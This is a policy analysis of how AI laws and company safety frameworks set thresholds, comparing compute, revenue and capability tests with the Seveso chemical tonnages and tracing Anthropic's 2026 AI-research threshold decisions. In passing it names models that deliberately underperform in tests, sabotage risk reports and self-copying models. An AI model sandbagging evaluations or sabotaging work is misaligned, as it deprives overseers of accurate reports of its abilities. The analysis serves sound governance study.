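The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more operations than that, a level no known model had reached. The threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but by then California's legislators had used the number in SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53.

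European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in December 2023. The Commission explained that this would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, then the most advanced models. Both thresholds were based on where the leading developers stood in late 2023, with the European one set just below their models and the American one just above. Neither figure came from a test showing that models become dangerous at that point. If Sacks's estimate is right, leading models now use ten times the amount set by the American threshold, which no known model had reached in 2023.

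The Seveso tonnages were also partly bargained, but the negotiators started from toxicity tests. Phosgene's lower tier begins at 0.3 tonnes and ammonia's at 50, an order that reflects tests showing phosgene is deadly at a much lower concentration. Negotiators could have argued for 40 or 60 tonnes of ammonia, but they could not sensibly have set its threshold below phosgene's. Arithmetic operations have no measured potency of this kind, and a compute threshold counts those that help a model learn virology the same as those that help it learn to write poetry.

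The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for only one type of model. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general figure. This was the closest American policy came to the industrial practice of setting separate thresholds for particular dangerous substances. California did not include the lower threshold in SB 53.

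### What revenue measures

Legislators can use revenue to judge roughly whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a testing team. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave this reason for a financial cutoff. To avoid burdening startups, it suggested covering companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends such exemptions as a way to slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

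Revenue is also a rough sign of reach. A developer that earns billions from its models has many customers, and a flaw could affect all of them. But a developer that gives its weights away can reach millions of people and earn very little. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no revenue would not be subject to California's heavier duties or to either of the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, which require revenue in addition to spending. Anthropic's June framework would cover it, because that framework requires only one of the two.

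Coverage also depends on which revenue counts, and when. California counts all revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a supermarket chain that trained one frontier model would probably be a large developer from the start. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. California also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a developer whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. A fast-growing company could release several models before then.

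None of these quantities measures how dangerous a model is. The Seveso threshold for chlorine is the same for a family firm as for a multinational, because the gas is equally toxic at either company's site. Exempting small developers makes sense if their models are much less likely to cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic's earlier proposal assumed. That assumption was easier to believe when a frontier training run cost more than most startups could raise.

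### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would base coverage only on characteristics of the company. For example, the law could cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or on compute. Many of the developer's duties would then concern its procedures and activities, with less attention to the properties of particular models.

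A trigger based on a developer's spending can cover models that a compute threshold would miss. OpenAI's o1-mini was probably too small to reach 10²⁶ operations, but OpenAI was among the biggest spenders in the industry, so a spending trigger would have covered the model. Many precautions also apply to the whole company rather than to a single model. A developer needs one system to prevent theft of its weights and one channel for employees to report problems, however many models it is training. The Seveso Directive similarly sets tonnages for substances but places the duties on the operator of the whole site.

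A threshold based on company size can miss a small company that builds something dangerous. For example, a team with a modest budget might fine-tune a published model to design viruses. A general compute threshold could easily miss that team too, but the threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models had some chance of covering similar work.

Spending is also harder to define than compute. A technology conglomerate would have to decide how much of a data centre's cost, or of an engineer's salary, belongs to AI development. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as well as on developing and training models. A developer just below $1 billion could therefore move into a higher tier by hiring more people to test its models for danger. This gives it a reason to do less testing, though the effect is probably small.

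The American state laws and the federal bill mix the two approaches, using compute to decide which developers are covered and money to decide how much they must do. LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommended a similar combination to California, with compute as an initial filter alongside tiered requirements, exemptions and capability tests. Which companies to include is still an open question there, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

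Combining compute and financial tests can exempt companies with large budgets as well as those with small ones, because a company must pass the compute test before its finances matter. A developer could spend $20 billion a year on dozens of models trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and have no duties under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, though a trigger based on spending alone would cover it.

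## How well does training compute predict dangerous capability?

Among models built with similar methods at about the same time, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. Compute predicts any one dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, much less reliably. Developers' methods also improve so quickly that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

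### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler set out the first full case for compute thresholds in 2024. Their argument linking compute to risk starts with scaling laws, which are observed patterns relating a model's training compute to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts data, such as the next word of a text. Each doubling of compute lowers loss by a roughly constant percentage.

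Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more directly. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests, or benchmarks, and fitted a single capability score for each model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 1.60, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. For models built with the same methods, the researchers relate the score to compute like this:

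C = k ln F + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. The constant k sets how much capability extra compute adds, and b is higher when the developer's methods are better. The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), or about 0.39, to the capability score. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is also the gap between the European and American thresholds for developers using the same methods.

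Developers can estimate compute before training, but they have to know which operations count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but that advice is now out of date. According to *AI software progress*, a list of work by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The European Union counts more than pre-training, which suits such models better.

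Outside checks on training compute are less developed than the case for using it as a measure implies. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that regulators have relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. A tamper-proof counter on each chip would be more thorough. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the counters would take another four years to spread widely enough.

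### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the current thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, Sara Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models. Much of her evidence concerns small models that overtake large ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

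These comparisons use the number of weights, whereas the laws count operations, and a developer can train a small model on much more text. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. The formula in the European Commission's guidelines gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama. Falcon has 22 times as many weights as Llama but used only about five times as much compute. Falcon still performed worse, so Hooker's point stands, but the examples exaggerate it.

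Hooker also argues that compute leaves out much of what makes a model risky. Two models can have the same training compute even if only one has had safety training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which makes the case more briefly for policymakers, compares compute to wattage, which is the same whether the electricity runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. But the Seveso Directive's tonnage thresholds also ignore safeguards, which the directive covers in the safety report instead.

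Hooker's objection to scaling laws is harder to answer. The laws predict loss, but regulators care about particular skills, many of which improve erratically as models grow. Code generation has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other skills have not. Researchers have also often fitted the laws to fewer than 100 models. She therefore sees no scientific basis for either threshold.

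She would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Each year, regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, chosen for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5% to 10%. The index would probably track ability better than compute alone. But many of the measures would be test results, which exist only after training. A percentile cutoff would also select the same share of models whether all of them are dangerous or none are.

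Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what compute thresholds are for, since the laws mostly use them to require notification and testing. Both sides call compute an imperfect proxy and want other measures alongside it, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide where regulators look first. In 2025, the California expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues accepted compute as a useful threshold but recommended that lawmakers combine it with other measures for most purposes. That seems right, because nobody has yet proposed a better measure that is available before training, and test results can correct some of the threshold's errors afterwards.

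### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute developers need to reach a given capability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho reviews the published estimates of its speed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that the required compute falls tenfold every year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

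Ho's 2025 study with Denain and others estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end, and tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

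If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations will take 10²⁵ after ln 10 / ln r years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 3 years 4 months |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 1 year 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 year 3 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
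| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The best guess is that the compute needed to match a given model falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer in December 2027 could use about 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained in December 2026 with just over 10²⁶. Within about two weeks, a developer could match a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations without exceeding the American threshold of 10²⁶. Progress is less smooth than that, but the example shows a limit to Heim and Koessler's argument that evasion is self-defeating, because their argument assumes that methods stay the same.

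The estimates vary so much partly because developers publish little about their training compute. Researchers often have only a handful of models with similar scores to compare, and a single pair can give an absurd result. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

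Small developers may also save less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10²³. Ho thinks much of the remaining progress came from better data, including data that developers generate with larger models.

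*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the compute threshold has to come down if small training runs can produce catastrophically dangerous models. But bigger budgets and cheaper chips are bringing more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models while catching a growing number of harmless ones.

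### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the Commission's formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, and R1's further training added only a fraction more. R1 therefore falls below both thresholds, even though it deserved a regulator's attention if o1 did.

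V3 also shows why Hooker wants clearer counting rules. Putting all 671 billion weights into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold, although the chips never performed most of those operations.

Ranking one company's models by training compute can put them in the wrong order of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, well below GPT-5, which took less compute to train. Even o1-mini, a small model probably trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, scores higher, at 2.16. GPT-5 and o1-mini both benefit from extra compute when answering.

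GPT-4 shows how false positives build up. Heim and Koessler listed it among the models that researchers estimated to be above 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024, when it was still close to the leading models. It now scores slightly below GPT-4o mini, a small, low-priced OpenAI model. A developer that used the same compute today with 2023 methods would still cross the European threshold, but its model would be far behind those that anyone can download.

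Compute thresholds can make both kinds of error with narrow biological models. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structure, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably miss even a dangerous one. The 2023 executive order's separate threshold of 10²³ was low enough to catch some of these models. However, Hooker reports that one of them, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. Galactica-120B could work with biological sequences but probably escaped the lower threshold because most of its training data was not biological. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds suit specialised tools, because data quality matters much more for these tools.

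### How far behind are open-weight models?

Leading companies keep a capability to themselves until open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by comparing open-weight models' scores with those of earlier closed models. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

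How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and the test. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag in general capability at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are.

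Even the longer lags leave regulators little time. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes. A regulator who finds a similar skill in a leading closed model may have only months before people can download a model that has it.

The lags don't show how much compute the followers needed. A developer that catches up in six months may have used as much compute as the leader, used a tenth as much with better methods, or trained its model on answers from the leader's model. Compute would look like a good proxy in the first case and a poor one in the second. Researchers need each model's training compute as well as its score to tell these cases apart.

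### Doubling the chlorine and doubling the compute

We can use physics to predict how doubling the chlorine in a tank changes the worst accident. In the simplest model, a burst tank releases a cloud that spreads equally in all directions, so the distance at which it reaches a given concentration grows with the cube root of the amount released. Doubling the chlorine increases that distance by about 26%. Real clouds are harder to predict, as the ASSURANCE teams found, but under the same conditions, releasing more gas doesn't make the cloud less dangerous.

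Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12, to a model's capability score. That is about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The score summarises many benchmarks, and a model can be better or worse at a particular skill than its score predicts. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have even done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although performance on some of these tasks recovered as models grew further.

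A small improvement in a basic skill can also make a large difference to a task with many steps. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will complete the whole attack 11% of the time. At 90% per step, the success rate for the whole attack rises to 35%, and at 95% per step it rises to 60%. A developer that knew exactly how much compute it had used to train a model would still have to test the model to find out which of these figures applied.

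## How are AI capability thresholds defined and tested?

Drawing a conclusion from a test of a model's hacking skill requires deciding how much skill is too much and judging whether the model has that much. The leading AI companies do both for their own models, under their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their frameworks since 2024.

### The wording of the thresholds

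Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it to cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

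Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI brings "dramatic acceleration", meaning two years' normal progress in one year. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each tripled in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain. For the acceleration condition, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the speed-up, and likely that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

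OpenAI uses two capability levels for each kind of danger. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In the table, OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

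| Developer | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significant help to people with basic training in making known weapons. Higher: can replace rare specialists in making new ones | No separate threshold | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or does the work without people | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
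| Google DeepMind | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Progress well above historical rates, or full automation of any AI research team at similar cost |

At each company, insiders make the decision. Anthropic's experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether it is adequate. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to senior management. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*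 concludes that DeepMind also relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Companies respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. For models at its lower biology threshold, Anthropic maintains filters that block dangerous requests and defences against theft of the weights. At the higher threshold, it extends this protection to more uses. The measures for its AI-research threshold include detailed logging of all critical AI development. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that when OpenAI published these rules, it had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before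 releasing a model that has reached a critical level.

Lawmakers require thresholds like these but leave the wording to developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must define tiers for each systemic risk they identify, based at least partly on capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, and to publish a justification within 30 days if they materially change their framework. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers also disclose when a model exceeds a threshold. The enacted law instead requires summaries of developers' risk assessments.

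### One determination, step by step

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4, could significantly help a novice to make a biological weapon.

An assessment like this starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. Here the person has some scientific training but no experience with dangerous organisms. They are held back partly by a lack of knowledge, such as how to obtain and grow an organism, and partly by a lack of laboratory skill.

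Developers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a proxy test. In one of Anthropic's tests, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use Claude Opus 4. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, about two and a half times as high. Because the test measured planning, it could show little about whether the volunteers could have carried out their plans.

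Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic gave the volunteers a version of Opus 4 without its usual safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer may still be able to. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. This helps an attacker who can recognise a correct answer. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the results were unlikely to be far off.

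The developer then compares the model with experts, because the same score can be poor on one test and excellent on another. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers troubleshooting in the laboratory. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. But a model that outscores virologists on a written test may still be unable to teach a beginner the manual skills that virologists take for granted.

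Anthropic's policy attaches no number to "significantly help", so a ratio of two and a half was not decisive by itself. Anthropic had to weigh all the evidence. It decided that it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Present, absent or not ruled out

A single success can show that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended test network without help, even if it fails on many other attempts. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, testers can say with about 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. That conclusion applies only to the tested task, with the prompts and tools the testers used, and it assumes that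 the model performed as well as it could.

Developers can deal with this by acting when they cannot rule a capability out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, though it did not report that Astra definitely had the capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

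Acting on a danger that nobody can rule out resembles HSE's practice of assuming that an accident will happen when its likelihood is very uncertain. This makes sense for AI where missing a danger would do far more harm than adding an unnecessary safeguard. It works less well as models improve, because developers eventually cannot confirm that any new model is below the threshold, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic was approaching that point in February 2026. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

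### The trial with 153 novices

The best direct test of the lower biology threshold so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a study run in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic code.

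AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result, which was how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four people with AI (about 5%) completed it, compared with five people without AI (almost 7%). The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. In cell culture, which means keeping living cells growing in a dish, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The best estimate from the pooled data was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

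The result suggests that written tests overestimate how much AI helps beginners in practice. In Anthropic's planning test with Opus 4, a model from the same period, volunteers with AI scored two and a half times as high as those without. But participants did different tasks in the two studies, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss an important effect. If AI really raised the completion rate from 7% to 13%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

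A single trial provides even less evidence about later models, and developers had already released newer ones by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. The trial also studied beginners, whereas Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns whether a model can replace a rare specialist on a professional team. A model could do that and still be of little use to beginners.

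Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed that higher threshold, although it had treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A randomised trial would be hard to run at this level. If only a few hundred people in the world have the relevant expertise, researchers would struggle to recruit enough of them, and could not safely ask them to design a weapon.

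### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

The AI-research threshold contains a number, so it should be easier to apply than a threshold that uses the phrase "significantly help". But Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows that applying a numerical threshold can still require a lot of judgement.

The company's February risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the report and found inadequate support for the report's conclusion about AI research, partly because the survey was small and people answer such questions unreliably (METR, 2026).

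In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where it gave a central estimate of just under 2 and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

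METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

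The main published evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much clearer once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

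Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, compared the published report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

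On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that the two statements are compatible because the first concerns where the company's research is heading and the second concerns a single model.

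Anthropic's policy lets it act on forecasts, because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. The Seveso Directive similarly counts anticipated stocks. Relying on forecasts also made sense given METR's figures, since an estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval cannot show whether the pace has doubled. But relying on them let Anthropic start its extra duties without answering METR's question of whether it should have started them in July.

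Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything. It must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and contains significant redactions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it must match them. On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

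### Thresholds that changed

Companies judge whether their models have reached the thresholds, and they can also change the thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would be evaluated further, and the company would prepare stronger safeguards faster, but they would no longer be automatic, because Anthropic no longer believed that the ability, at the level first described, made them necessary. Anthropic also stopped specifying tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for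 the board to approve each one. Instead, the company had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the company, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to say that a model failed.

In March 2025 Anthropic defined two capability thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached this threshold, and the policy it published two weeks later replaced the threshold. The current policy has no threshold at that level, though Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier ones that are easier to measure.

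Readers could take the February 2026 version of the remaining threshold to mean either that AI had doubled the overall pace of progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified the pace of progress, and described its changes to the threshold as mostly clarifications. Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling productivity, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and each new improvement is harder to find. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace might require researchers to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If the company had chosen the productivity reading, it would probably have crossed the threshold well before November.

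In July Anthropic also said it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if AI made a company's researchers much faster but a chip shortage slowed their experiments by the same amount, the pace of progress would not change and the company would remain below the threshold. Anthropic chose this rule because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

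The biggest change was to what Anthropic would do after crossing a threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with plans the company expects to carry out on its own and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

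In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its framework, choosing to handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also listed several dangers for further research, including models that deliberately underperform in tests, but set no thresholds for them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only dangers the company has already named and can measure.

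Google DeepMind has kept its critical capability levels, but in September 2025 it narrowed their definitions to focus on the threats that most need strict safeguards. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The commentary on the April 2026 version welcomes the new levels but calls the section on governance thin.

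### A tonne and a significant amount of help

Two inspectors who weigh the same tank of chlorine should agree to within a few kilograms, and if it holds 9.5 tonnes, both will place it below the lower-tier threshold of 10. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also at 95% of the threshold, at 1.9 out of 2, but its confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The equivalent range for the tank would be 7.5 to 14 tonnes. Assessors don't even have an agreed scale for "significantly help". One might require AI to double a novice's chance of success, while another might be alarmed by an increase of a tenth if enough people tried.

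Anthropic accepts this vagueness in order to stay flexible. It says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Developers can also argue that a vague measure of danger is better than an exact measure of something else. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a weapon at least addresses the danger, whereas training compute can be known precisely without revealing whether the model knows any virology. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) similarly ranks dangerous-capability tests above general benchmarks, and benchmarks above compute, for how faithfully they reflect capability, though the better measures also cost more.

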